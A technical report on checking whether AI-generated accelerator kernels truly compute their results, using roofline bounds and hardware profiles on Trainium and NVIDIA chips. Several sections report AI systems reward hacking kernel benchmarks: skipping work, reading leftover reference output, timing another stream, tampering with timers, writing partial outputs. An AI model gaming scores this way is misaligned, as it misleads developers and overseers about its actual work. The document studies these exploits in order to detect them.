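# Using hardware profiles to check whether fast accelerator kernels do their intended computation

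## Accelerator kernels and why a claimed speedup needs checking

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic that neural networks need in large amounts, mainly multiplying large matrices. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and others make their own accelerators. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on such a chip, such as a matrix multiplication, or a few fused operations, such as a matrix multiplication and the addition of a bias. Most researchers never write kernels. They describe a network in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls a ready-made kernel for each step.

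One kernel can run several times faster than another that performs the same operation on the same chip, depending on how each splits the work and moves the data. Writing the fast one takes rare skill. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a kernel for the central operation of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. FlashAttention appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer, and engineers took two years from the release of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs to adapt it to them.

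AI systems now write kernels too, and developers usually score these kernels by speedup, which is the running time of a trusted reference implementation divided by the running time of the new kernel. A high score can mean that the kernel is fast, but the speedup is false if the kernel skipped the computation or did work that the timer missed. A hardware profile helps distinguish these cases. It uses timestamps and event counters on the chip to record what each part of the chip did during a run, and real computation is hard to do without physical activity in particular parts of the chip.

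### The parts of an accelerator core

Trainium, the accelerator family AWS designs for its own cloud, is a clear example because separate hardware handles arithmetic and data transfer. The original Trainium chip has two identical cores. AWS's *Trainium/Inferentia2 Architecture Guide for NKI* describes the inside of a core. NKI, the Neuron Kernel Interface, is the Python-based language for writing Trainium kernels.

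Four compute engines do the arithmetic. The tensor engine multiplies matrices on a grid of 128 by 128 processing elements, with a peak of 92 trillion floating-point operations (FLOPs) a second on 16-bit numbers. The vector engine handles operations whose outputs each depend on several inputs, such as summing a row or adding two arrays. The scalar engine applies a function to each element separately, such as the non-linear functions between a network's layers. The general-purpose engine, which AWS calls GpSimd, has eight small processors that run ordinary C or C++ code for work that doesn't suit the other three. All four engines run separate instruction streams in parallel, and an engine waits only when it depends on another's result.

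The compute engines work on data in two small on-chip memories. SBUF, the state buffer, holds 24 MiB and is the general working store. PSUM, the partial-sum buffer, holds 2 MiB and receives the tensor engine's products. The main memory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is outside the core and holds 32 GiB for the whole chip. Each core has sixteen direct-memory-access (DMA) engines, which can move data between HBM and SBUF at up to 27 GiB a second each while the compute engines run. AWS kept this arrangement for the later Trainium3 and enlarged SBUF to 32 MiB.

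| Trainium part | Job | Nearest part of an NVIDIA GPU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tensor engine | Multiplies matrices | Tensor cores |
| Vector engine | Sums, maxima, arithmetic on pairs of arrays | CUDA cores, the ordinary arithmetic units |
| Scalar engine | Functions of single elements | Special function units and CUDA cores |
| GpSimd engine | Everything else | CUDA cores running general code |
| SBUF | On-chip working store | Shared memory and registers |
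| PSUM | Running totals of matrix products | Registers; dedicated tensor memory on Blackwell data-centre GPUs |
| HBM | Main memory | HBM, or "global memory" |
| DMA engines | Move data on and off the core | Tensor Memory Accelerator on Hopper and later; otherwise load and store instructions |

A GPU profile separates computation from data movement less cleanly than a Trainium profile does. A large GPU repeats its units across a hundred or more blocks, and in many kernels the threads that do the arithmetic also fetch the data.

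### One matrix multiplication, step by step

In an example from AWS, a kernel multiplies a 128 × 256 matrix *x* by a 256 × 512 matrix *y*. Each entry of the result is a sum of 256 products, but the tensor engine can sum at most 128 in one pass. The kernel therefore splits each matrix into two tiles along the shared dimension and computes *x₀y₀* + *x₁y₁*.

1. Load. The DMA engines copy the tiles from HBM into SBUF. With 16-bit numbers that means 64 KiB for *x* and 256 KiB for *y*.
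2. Multiply. The tensor engine takes in *x₀* and holds it in place, then streams *y₀* across it. The 128 × 512 product lands in PSUM.
3. Accumulate. The engine takes in *x₁* and streams *y₁* across it. This time PSUM adds the new product to the old one instead of overwriting it.
4. Evict. The vector or scalar engine copies the finished sum from PSUM to SBUF, which frees PSUM for the next tile.
5. Store. The DMA engines write the result back to HBM, another 128 KiB if the kernel has rounded it to 16 bits.

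The arithmetic takes about 33.6 million FLOPs. The tensor engine needs roughly 512 clock cycles to stream a tile of *y*, so the two passes occupy it for about 0.37 microseconds at its clock rate of 2.8 GHz. Real workloads repeat this process many times. Multiplying a 4096 × 8192 matrix by an 8192 × 8192 one takes 32,768 full-sized passes, or about 6 milliseconds of continuous tensor-engine work.

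A kernel that does the intended computation must use both the DMA engines and the tensor engine. The inputs start in HBM and the result has to end there, so the DMA engines must move at least that much data. For a large matrix multiplication, only the tensor engine can compute the products in a competitive time. (The chip's peak rates also set a minimum running time, called the roofline bound.) If a profile of that 8192-wide multiplication shows that the tensor engine barely ran, something is wrong, even if the output looks correct.

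The expected pattern depends on the operation, though. Softmax and normalisation make little use of the tensor engine, so an idle tensor engine isn't suspicious there. AWS notes that programmers also use the tensor engine to transpose a matrix, by multiplying it with an identity matrix, so a busy engine doesn't prove that useful multiplication took place.

### The usual acceptance test

Most kernel tests check only the output and the running time. The standard test of this kind is KernelBench, which Ouyang and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton published in February 2025. It contains 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel can fuse, and 50 complete network architectures. Each task supplies a reference implementation in PyTorch, and a language model has to write a faster replacement.

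The harness, the software that runs the submitted kernel, checks the output first. It generates five sets of random inputs with fixed shapes, runs the reference and the new kernel on each, and compares the results. The comparison allows some tolerance because adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* page gives the original tolerance as 0.01, both absolute and relative. In the usual reading, an output passes if it lies within 0.01 + 0.01 × |*r*| of the reference value *r*, which is a loose limit when the correct values are small.

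Timing comes next. The harness runs each implementation three times to warm up the GPU, then 100 times between timestamps, and takes the mean:

speedup = *T*(reference) / *T*(kernel)

The benchmark's headline figure, fast*ₚ*, is the share of tasks on which a model's kernel is correct and has a speedup above *p*.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether five inputs are enough by running 100 generated kernels on five inputs and again on a hundred. Fifty kernels passed every time, nineteen gave wrong values every time, and the rest failed to compile, crashed or returned the wrong shape. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others, which is decent evidence that five inputs catch ordinary bugs. It is much weaker evidence about kernels produced by a long search for a higher score, because such a search keeps any kernel that passes, even if it has a bug.

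Ouyang and colleagues also note that no finite test can prove two programs equivalent, because the general problem is undecidable. A more practical problem is that, however many inputs are tested, passing shows only that the right numbers were in the output memory when the harness read it, not that the kernel calculated them. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, lists kernels that do nothing and still pass because the harness reads their output from memory where the reference has just left the correct answer.

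The timing can also be misleading, because the test compares outputs in one set of runs and measures time in another. A kernel that gives correct outputs in the first set may not do the computation in the second. The timer also records the interval between two events regardless of what happens in between. The same update describes submissions that compute on one CUDA stream, a queue of GPU work, while the harness times a different one. These problems can greatly inflate the score. The updated benchmark's square matrix multiplication takes 3.81 milliseconds on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. If an empty kernel returned in 5 microseconds, the formula would credit it with a speedup of more than 700.

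Some large speedups are legitimate. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix, and the PyTorch reference builds the whole diagonal matrix, zeros included, before multiplying. Several models wrote kernels that instead scale each row of the other matrix by the matching diagonal entry. These kernels give the same answer and run more than 12 times faster.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

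The test's weakness became public almost immediately. On 20 February 2025, two days after the date on the KernelBench paper, the Japanese startup Sakana AI released *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), a report on a system that writes kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. The system had several language models propose kernels, tested them, and fed the best ones back as examples for the next round. Lange and colleagues reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's own on 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks. On the project's results page, they claimed far larger speedups for single operations, with 381 times for instance normalisation and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices.

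Outsiders could not reproduce the gains. A Twitter user, main_horse, tested the kernels and helped to establish that the system had found a way to "cheat", as Sakana put it. The report's limitations section describes a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reprints a less reassuring statement from a few days later, in which Sakana refers to "a number of cases", adds that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and apologises to readers. In the report's ablation experiments, which used other settings, the lower triangular task ran at a little over 4 times PyTorch's speed.

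The search method made this outcome likely. A kernel that evades the check and does no work gets the best time, so even if nobody intends to cheat, the system ranks it first and shows it to the language models as a pattern to build on.

In September 2025, Sakana's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported an average speedup of 3.13 times for a newer version of the system on KernelBench's 200 easier tasks. Excluding tasks with exploitable flaws reduced the average to 1.49 times. Some kernels had passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. The results show that the system produced real gains, but that most of the apparent average gain was in tasks where the measurement could not be trusted. They come from a new run, so they do not correct the February median, which a few extreme values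 would hardly change anyway.

### Kernel-writing agents in 2026

In KernelBench's first results, the best language models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks. Agents have improved a lot since, including on Trainium, which has far less example code than NVIDIA's chips. In *NKI-Agent*, Tang, Huan and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tools to compile and check its kernels on real Trainium hardware, with up to ten rounds per task. It solved 77.3% of 150 tasks, compared with 6% when it had a single attempt and no tools. With the tools, it solved 74% of the 50 hardest tasks, which include whole Transformer layers. Anthropic has released stronger models since. The experiment measured only the kernels' correctness, not their speed, so the agent had no speed score to inflate.

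*Speeding up NKI (AWS Trainium) kernels with Autocomp* (Hong, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) describes a search system that took Trainium kernels already optimised by AWS's own engineers and made them 1.9 times faster on average (a geometric mean). One convolution kernel became 17 times faster. Hong and colleagues explain that the original kernel kept spilling data from on-chip memory to main memory (HBM), whereas the new version reuses data on the chip. A profile can test this explanation, because HBM traffic should drop sharply while the amount of arithmetic stays the same.

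Kernel optimization agents still produce both real and false speedups. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), Hari, Balaji and colleagues at NVIDIA ran agents on 59 KernelBench problems. Their best GPT-5 configuration averaged 2.07 times PyTorch's speed. They found that without integrity checks, reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times too high.

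Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting how it is measured instead of doing the task. NIST, the US standards institute, traces it to reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to use a loophole that earns a high reward. Reward hacking is also a concern outside kernel writing. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had a model audit 731 coding runs by Claude Opus 4.8 for cases where the agent had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out, and proposes tighter test environments in response. Kernel competitions are especially exposed because entrants can often read the evaluation code. *KernelGuard* (*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*), a paper by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports exploits that got past the verifier in such contests, including some that tampered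 with the timer and some that produced scores no physical chip could reach.

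## Calculating the least work and time an honest kernel needs

The easiest way to check a claimed speedup is to calculate a running time that no honest kernel can beat. This requires knowing only the operation, the shapes of its tensors and the chip's peak rates, without a profile or the kernel's source code. The same calculation gives the amounts of arithmetic and data movement that a profile should show, so it makes sense to do it before capturing one.

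### The roofline bound

Every operation needs some minimum number of FLOPs, and the chip has to move some minimum number of bytes to and from main memory. A good kernel overlaps the two by fetching the next tile while it works on the current one. The least possible time is therefore the longer of the two times, not their sum. Trainium's compute engines also run in parallel, so each kind of arithmetic gets its own term:

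*T* = max( minimum bytes / memory bandwidth, matrix FLOPs / matrix peak, other FLOPs / vector peak )

This is the roofline bound. Its inputs are simple to count:

1. Bytes. Add up the sizes of all input and output tensors, counting each tensor once. Leave out intermediate results, because a fused kernel can keep them on the chip.
2. Matrix FLOPs. Multiplying an *M* × *K* matrix by a *K* × *N* matrix takes 2*MNK* FLOPs, because each of the *MN* results needs *K* multiplications and about as many additions.
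3. Other FLOPs. Count the additions, exponentials, divisions and so on for one element, then multiply by the number of elements.

An operation's arithmetic intensity is its FLOPs divided by its minimum bytes. The ridge point is the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth, and at that intensity arithmetic and transfer take equally long. An operation is compute-bound if its intensity is above the ridge point and memory-bound if it is below. Faster memory would not lower the minimum time of a compute-bound operation.

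Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's KernelBench update works through the example of a kernel that multiplies two 4096 × 4096 matrices on an H100 in BF16, a 16-bit format. The multiplication takes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion, floating-point operations (FLOPs). The H100 can do about 990 trillion a second in this format, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both inputs once and writing the result once moves about 96 MB, which takes 0.029 milliseconds at 3.35 TB a second. The lower bound is the larger of the two times, 0.138 milliseconds, and if a kernel is faster than that, something is wrong.

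The intensity here is roughly 1,400 FLOPs per byte and the H100's ridge point is about 296, so the multiplication is compute-bound. Intensity grows with matrix size, because doubling the width of square matrices multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four. On this chip, a square BF16 multiplication becomes compute-bound at a width of about 900.

The bound is very optimistic. It excludes kernel launch time and assumes that the tensor cores are fully used throughout and that the kernel fetches every input from HBM exactly once. Well-optimised kernels normally take longer, so the Stanford lab also advises a closer look at any kernel whose time almost exactly matches the bound.

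### A softmax that ran 283 times too fast

Softmax turns each row of a matrix into positive numbers that sum to 1 by taking the exponential of every entry and dividing by the sum of the row's exponentials. It needs only a few FLOPs per element, so a large softmax is memory-bound on any current accelerator. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) had language models write kernels for 60 KernelBench tasks and ran them on A100 GPUs. The harness reported a 283x speedup for one softmax kernel.

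The input was a 4096 × 393,216 BF16 tensor, which has 1.61 billion elements of two bytes each. An honest kernel therefore has to read 3.2 GB and write another 3.2 GB. The 80 GB A100 has a peak bandwidth of about 2 TB a second, so the transfer takes at least 3.2 milliseconds. At the 1.5 TB a second that Agarwal and colleagues consider achievable, it takes 4.3 milliseconds.

A bound on the running time is also a bound on the speedup:

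greatest honest speedup = *T*(reference) / *T*(bound)

For the 283-fold speedup to be real, the reference must have taken at least 0.9 seconds. A plain softmax reads the input three times (to find each row's maximum, to sum the exponentials and to compute the results) and writes once. That moves 12.9 GB and takes about 6.4 milliseconds at peak bandwidth. A perfect kernel would be at most twice as fast. Agarwal and colleagues used the fastest of three PyTorch timings as their reference, which makes a reference time of almost a second even less believable.

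They investigated the kernel only because its score was physically impossible. The kernel had written 0.3% of its output (about 10 MB of 3.2 GB), and the output's rows summed to 0.0026 instead of 1. The numerical check had accepted this because the correct values were far smaller than its tolerance. A separate anti-cheating check for forbidden library calls had found none.

### Bounds and scores in three benchmarks

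Several benchmarks now calculate a bound for every task. Their designers mainly want to know how much a kernel can still improve, which they can't tell from its speedup over PyTorch.

NKIBench is a set of 14 Trainium tasks from real language-model workloads. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AccelOpt*, built it to test a kernel-writing agent, and they use the three-term formula above. Their figures for one core of the first Trainium chip are a bandwidth of 440 GB a second, a matrix peak of 23.75 trillion FLOPs a second on 32-bit numbers, and a vector peak of 0.287 trillion, which is the sum of the vector and scalar engines' rates. The matrix peak is 83 times the vector peak, so the FLOPs outside an operation's matrix products can set the minimum time even if they are only 2% of the total. Nine of the 14 tasks are bound by matrix arithmetic, three by memory and two by vector arithmetic.

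One NKIBench task multiplies a 4096 × 5120 matrix by a 5120 × 12,288 matrix. The 515 GFLOP of arithmetic takes at least 21.7 milliseconds, while moving the 537 MB of data takes only 1.2 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues list a latency of 35.3 milliseconds, so the kernel reaches 21.7 / 35.3, or 62%, of peak. NKIBench uses this ratio of minimum time to measured time as its score. Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues' agent raised the average score from 49% to 61%.

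*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) covers 235 problems from 124 AI models on NVIDIA's B200 GPU. "SOL" stands for speed of light, NVIDIA's name for the roofline bound. A tool called SOLAR derives the bound automatically. It runs the PyTorch reference to record which operators the program calls and on what shapes, rewrites each operator as a formula over tensor indices, and counts FLOPs and bytes from the formulas. If SOLAR has no rule for an operator, a language model writes one, and SOLAR tests the rule by comparing its results with PyTorch's. SOLAR then subtracts the memory traffic that fusion would avoid. The bound is the larger of total FLOPs divided by compute throughput and remaining bytes divided by memory bandwidth.

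The SOL score compares a kernel's time *Tₖ* with both the bound *T*(SOL) and the time *T*(base) of an already optimised baseline:

*S* = (*T*(base) − *T*(SOL)) / ((*Tₖ* − *T*(SOL)) + (*T*(base) − *T*(SOL)))

Suppose the bound is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A kernel scores 0.5 if it takes 100 microseconds, 0.67 if it takes 75, and 1 if it takes 50. In a first run that used the PyTorch reference as the baseline, NVIDIA's own agent reached a median score of 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap between the baseline and the bound. If a kernel runs faster than the bound, Lin and colleagues re-examine the bound and inspect the kernel for reward hacking.

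Huawei's benchmark for its Ascend 910B2 chip has a more detailed bound. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, model six hardware units that run at the same time. One multiplies matrices, one does vector arithmetic, and four move data between different levels of memory. For a given set of implementation choices *δ*, such as the tile shape and the number of active cores, unit *k* needs time *tₖ*(*δ*). The slowest unit sets the kernel's time, and the limit is the best result over all the choices:

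*T*(HW) = min over *δ* of ( max over *k* of *tₖ*(*δ*) )

Data movement sets the limit in 63% of the 1,060 test cases, vector arithmetic in 26% and matrix multiplication in 11%. On a similar mix of work, checking the byte count will catch more impossible claims than checking the matrix FLOPs.

| | NKIBench | SOL-ExecBench | CANN Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip | AWS Trainium 1 and 2 | NVIDIA B200 | Huawei Ascend 910B2 |
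| Limits in the bound | Bandwidth, matrix peak, vector peak | Bandwidth, compute peak | Six units, with on-chip buffer sizes |
| Score | Bound / measured time | Position between baseline and bound | Same formula as SOL-ExecBench |
| Kernel exactly at the bound | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Kernel that matches the baseline | Depends on the baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kernel faster than the bound | Above 100% | Audit | Above 1, with a review |

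Gao and colleagues allow scores above 1 and say they could come from a mistake in deriving the limit, an exploit in the measurement, or a gap in the model of the chip. Elsewhere they write that no real implementation can beat the limit. That claim is too strong, because the limit depends on a search over implementation choices. If the search misses a better design, the calculated minimum is too high and an honest kernel can beat it.

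Measuring headroom and catching false speedups require different bounds. A bound used to measure headroom should be close to what a real kernel can achieve, so it should include on-chip memory limits and other practical overheads. A bound used to refute a claimed speedup should leave out any doubtful restriction, because a mistaken one could make an honest kernel look impossibly fast.

### When an honest kernel beats the calculated bound

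An honest kernel can beat a bound if the calculation included work the operation doesn't need or underestimated the chip's speed, and both mistakes are easy to make.

The most common error is to count the work the reference does instead of the work the result requires. In one KernelBench task, the kernel multiplies two upper-triangular matrices, whose entries below the diagonal are all zero. The PyTorch reference does a full multiplication and then masks the lower half. A kernel in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments wrote 50.01% of its output and passed all their checks. That share is correct, because the upper triangle of a 4096-wide matrix, including the diagonal, contains 50.01% of the entries. If a kernel also skips the zeros in the inputs, it needs only about a sixth of the FLOPs in a full multiplication, so a bound based on 2*N*³ would be about six times too high. The softmax kernel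 that wrote 0.3% of its output should have written all of it, because every entry of a softmax is above zero.

Algebra can also remove work. The SiLU function, *x* / (1 + e⁻ˣ), takes about four operations per element as written. The agent that Zhang and colleagues built rewrote it as *x* · sigmoid(*x*), which uses a dedicated Trainium instruction. This makes the vector term the least reliable part of NKIBench's formula. For the benchmark's 4096 × 7168 SiLU task, transfer takes 0.53 milliseconds and four operations per element take 0.41 milliseconds, so memory transfer still sets the bound. Counting six operations would have raised the bound to 0.61 milliseconds, which an honest kernel using the dedicated instruction could beat.

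In extreme cases, a task needs no calculation at all. Hari and colleagues describe a KernelBench problem that multiplies matrices, takes a maximum that leaves one value per row, subtracts the mean of that single value and applies GELU, which maps zero to zero, so the output is always zero. Their agents often discovered this and wrote kernels that only fill the output with zeros. They concede that this could count as a valid optimisation, but it isn't what the task was meant to test, and they dropped the problem. Whether such a kernel is honest depends on what the task's author wanted, which can't be determined from hardware limits. The Stanford lab has since repaired some KernelBench tasks whose steps cancelled out.

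Faster algorithms are a subtler exception, because 2*MNK* is the number of FLOPs the standard method uses, not the fewest possible. Strassen's algorithm multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and the entries can themselves be large blocks. Applying it once removes an eighth of the matrix FLOPs, and applying it twice removes 23%, because it then needs 49 block multiplications instead of 64. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generates kernels from this family of algorithms. The kernels' rates, calculated as 2*MNK* divided by running time, often exceed the chip's theoretical peak.

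The gains are modest, though, because these algorithms require extra additions and memory traffic. FalconGEMM beat the best standard libraries by 7.5% to 17.9% on average, depending on the chip and number format. The algorithms don't help when a multiplication is memory-bound, and they lose some numerical accuracy. Strassen's method could therefore explain a matrix multiplication that takes 10% less time than the standard bound, but not one that takes 50% less.

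Precision makes a much larger difference. On an H100, the 137 GFLOP multiplication takes at least 2 milliseconds in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In TF32, a shortened format that the tensor cores accept for 32-bit data, the minimum is 0.28 milliseconds, compared with 0.14 in BF16 and 0.07 in the 8-bit format FP8. The checker has to determine which formats the task allows and use the peak throughput of the fastest one. Hari and colleagues let their agents use reduced precision on 32-bit tensors, so they test for cheating with a bound based on 16-bit arithmetic. SOL-ExecBench is stricter and treats an unapproved drop in precision as an exploit.

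Sparse data, which contains many zeros, raises a similar problem. NVIDIA's tensor cores can skip some zeros and double their rate if the zeros follow a fixed pattern. SOLAR uses only tensor shapes, so it misses savings that depend on the values. Hari and colleagues consider such shortcuts unlikely in KernelBench because its inputs are random. Specification sheets often print the doubled rate. Using that rate for ordinary dense data halves the bound, so the check misses more false speedups but doesn't wrongly flag honest kernels.

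Peak rates also depend on clock speed. Lin and colleagues lock the B200 at 1,500 MHz and calculate the bound for that frequency. If an H100 runs at its top speed of about 1,980 MHz but the bound is calculated for 1,500 MHz, the minimum compute time comes out about a third too high. The clock can also run slower than assumed. Zhu and colleagues saw an H20 GPU hit its power limit and slow from 1.80 to 1.61 GHz during a heavy multiplication, which makes an honest kernel slower than the bound suggests.

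An honest kernel can beat a time bound calculated from typical hardware figures, so the bound needs to use peak ones. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the time to update a model's 14.7 billion parameters during training. Each update reads a parameter and its gradient and writes the parameter back, which moves six bytes per parameter in BF16, or 88 GB overall. At an "achievable" 1.5 TB a second this should take 59 milliseconds, but they measured 56 without any cheating. With the A100's peak bandwidth, the bound would have been about 44 milliseconds.

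Operation counts can differ by a factor of two because some tools count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while others count them as two. Lin and colleagues illustrate SOLAR with a problem that moves about 126 MB at an intensity of 427 and has a bound of 0.06 milliseconds. That implies about 0.9 quadrillion operations a second, roughly half of what a B200 should manage on dense BF16 data at 1,500 MHz. One explanation is that the intensity counts each multiply-add once. This is worth checking first when comparing a profile with a published bound, since a factor of two is larger than many real speedups.

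Caches can reduce the number of bytes a kernel moves to and from HBM during a timed run. If the inputs are still in the GPU's cache from an earlier run, the kernel doesn't have to fetch them from HBM, and a small output may still be in the cache when the timer stops. SOL-ExecBench overwrites a 256 MB buffer before each timed run to push old data out. The size of the cache limits the reduction, so the A100's 40 MB main cache makes little difference to a softmax that has to move 6.4 GB.

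Launch overhead only adds time, so it never makes an honest kernel beat the bound, but it can hide a dishonest one. In the original KernelBench, dozens of tasks ran for only microseconds on an H100. The ReLU task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took 0.013 milliseconds. Starting any kernel takes several microseconds, so a kernel that does nothing can still take longer than the bound for such a small task. The Stanford lab enlarged the ReLU task until it took 6.97 milliseconds, and aimed to bring all the single-operation and fused tasks into a range of 1 to 15 milliseconds. Hari and colleagues solve the problem by measuring only the time that the kernel spends on the GPU.

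With so many sources of error, it makes sense to leave a margin. Hari and colleagues flag a kernel only if it runs more than 10% below their 16-bit bound, and Baslak and colleagues use conservative time floors in a live kernel competition. With a 10% margin, the parameter update would not have been flagged, but some Strassen kernels and the triangular multiplication still would have been, so a person still has to review the flagged kernels.

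### Kernels that stay within the bound

Agarwal and colleagues' results included another false softmax on the same tensor, which no minimum time limit would have caught. The kernel split each row into pieces of 1,024 elements and applied softmax to each piece separately, so every row of the output summed to 384, the number of pieces, instead of 1. But the kernel filled the whole output, and its speedup was a believable 1.741x. For two days, the team thought it was their best result.

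Ordinary kernels also run far enough below the hardware limit that they could skip much of their work without appearing to exceed it. NKIBench's starting kernels reached 49% of peak on average. If a kernel at that level skipped half of its work and took half the time, it would appear to run at 98% of peak, still within the bound. On GPUs the gap can be larger. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit. A kernel could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time, so a false tenfold speedup on such a task would not break the bound.

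If a kernel finishes in less time than a correct lower bound, it did not do the intended computation. Taking longer than the bound shows only that it had enough time to do so.

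## Capturing a hardware profile that can serve as evidence

A checker has to record the chip's activity during a run to find out what the kernel did. Chip makers built their profilers to help engineers speed up kernels they already trust, so the default settings don't always suit verification. A profile is useful evidence only if it covers the same work that was scored and the checker knows how much the profiler changed the run.

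### Timelines and totals

Profilers produce timelines, which list events with their start and end times, and totals, which sum the hardware counter readings over a whole run. Neuron Explorer, the profiler for Trainium, produces both. AWS's *Profile Parquet Schema Reference* describes one table with a row for each instruction, another with a row for each DMA packet, and a summary table with totals such as the bytes read from HBM. NVIDIA has two separate programs: Nsight Systems records a timeline of kernel launches and memory copies on every stream, and Nsight Compute reads the counters for individual kernels.

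Totals show how much work the chip did, which the checker can compare with the FLOPs and bytes calculated beforehand. Totals don't show when the work happened, so the checker needs a timeline to establish whether the multiplications ran within the interval and on the stream that the harness timed. A timeline can also explain a strange total. *Fake Runs, Real Fixes* (Zarkadas, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which an operation has a low average arithmetic rate for no visible reason. The timeline shows the compute units waiting for a transfer that the program started too late.

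Adding up durations from a timeline can overstate how much work an engine did, though. In a sample listing from AWS, the tensor engine spends 306 microseconds on 879 matrix multiplications, 148 on loading the matrices that it holds in place, and 85 on semaphore instructions, which engines use to signal and wait for each other. If all three were counted as work, 16% of the total would be mostly synchronisation. Instructions can also overlap, so their summed durations can exceed the kernel's running time. Neuron Explorer's active-time fields avoid both problems by merging overlapping instructions and leaving out semaphore waits.

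### The capture procedure

The steps below apply to any accelerator.

1. Fix the task. Use the same tensor shapes, number formats, inputs and compiler settings as the scored run, and record them next to the calculated minimum FLOPs and bytes.
2. Isolate the device. Stop all other jobs on the chip. A GPU's main-memory counters cover the whole chip, so another program's traffic can end up in the kernel's total.
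3. Warm up. The first execution often includes one-off delays. AWS's *Profile a NKI Kernel* recommends the option `--profile-nth-exec=2`, which runs the program twice and records the second run.
4. Control clocks and caches. Lock the clock frequency if the chip allows it, and decide whether each run starts with an empty cache. Use the same settings for the timed runs, or at least note the difference.
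5. Profile the reference and the candidate in the same way, with the same profiler version, counters and options. The reference is also a test of the set-up. If PyTorch's own matrix multiplication doesn't show roughly the expected FLOPs, the capture is faulty. A reference often launches several kernels, and the checker has to add up their totals before comparing them with one fused kernel.
6. Match the profile to the scored run, and keep the raw files so that someone else can repeat the analysis.

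Matching the profile to the timed program takes the most care, because the profile usually comes from an extra run. On Trainium, the compiler saves the finished program, with every hardware instruction, in a file called a NEFF. The command `neuron-explorer capture` then runs that file on the chip and writes the trace to a second file. The harness isn't involved in this run, so the checker has to confirm that the harness timed the same NEFF. The NEFF's header contains an identifier and a hash for this purpose. According to AWS, if the program and trace have different identifiers, they come from different compilations. The profile's metadata also records whether the run used real hardware or a simulator.

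On a GPU, the checker can match each launch by its kernel name, its grid size (the number of thread blocks it starts) and its place in the sequence. For *KEET*, a system that explains profiles to programmers, Davis, Rydzy and colleagues (2026) profile the longest-running launch of a kernel, or one with the median time if several take equally long. That choice is sensible for finding bottlenecks but risky for verification, because if a kernel computes its result once and then reuses it, its longest launch would still show the full computation. The profile should therefore cover launches from the timed loop, preferably all of them.

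The harness and the profiler should also measure similar running times. If the harness measured 0.5 milliseconds and the profiler measures 6 for the same kernel, differences in clock speed and cache contents can't explain the gap, and the two runs probably did different work. It helps if the benchmark's operator captures the profile, rather than the agent that wrote the kernel. *HPCAgent-Bench*, by Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026), already separates these roles for ordinary tests by having an external judge check and time every submission.

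### Signals to collect

| Signal | Trainium (Neuron Explorer) | NVIDIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running time | `total_time` | `gpu__time_duration.sum` |
| Tensor-engine active time | `tensor_engine_active_time` | `sm__pipe_tensor_op_hmma_cycles_active` |
| Matrix instructions | `matmul_instruction_count` | `sm__inst_executed_pipe_tensor.sum` |
| Matrix FLOPs | `hardware_flops`, minus `transpose_flops` | Instructions × FLOPs per instruction |
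| Bytes read from HBM | `hbm_read_bytes` | `dram__bytes_read.sum` |
| Bytes written to HBM | `hbm_write_bytes` | `dram__bytes_write.sum` |
| DMA activity | `dma_active_time`, `dma_transfer_total_bytes` | Memory copies in Nsight Systems; transfers inside a kernel appear in the HBM bytes |
| Kernels launched | `NkiKernelCallSites` table | Launches in Nsight Systems |
| Streams used | Core and DMA queue of each event | Stream of each launch in Nsight Systems |

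NVIDIA's metric names vary between chips, and the H100 alone has about 236,000 metrics, calculated from 2,785 raw counters. jvoltci's *ncu metrics*, a set of working notes, narrows the list to eight for language-model inference, including the tensor-core counter in the table. The "hmma" in its name stands for half-precision matrix instructions. Integer matrix instructions have a different counter, so a kernel that multiplies 8-bit integers can keep the tensor cores busy while the hmma counter stays at zero. Running the reference first reveals whether the wrong counter was chosen.

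On Trainium, the totals cover the whole compiled program. If the kernel under test is one layer of a network, the checker has to use the table of call sites to find the instructions that belong to it. According to AWS's *Neuron Explorer Glossary*, a transfer that the program scheduled but skipped at run time can still count towards `static_dma_size`, but not towards `dma_transfer_total_bytes`. Only the second field is therefore evidence that data moved.

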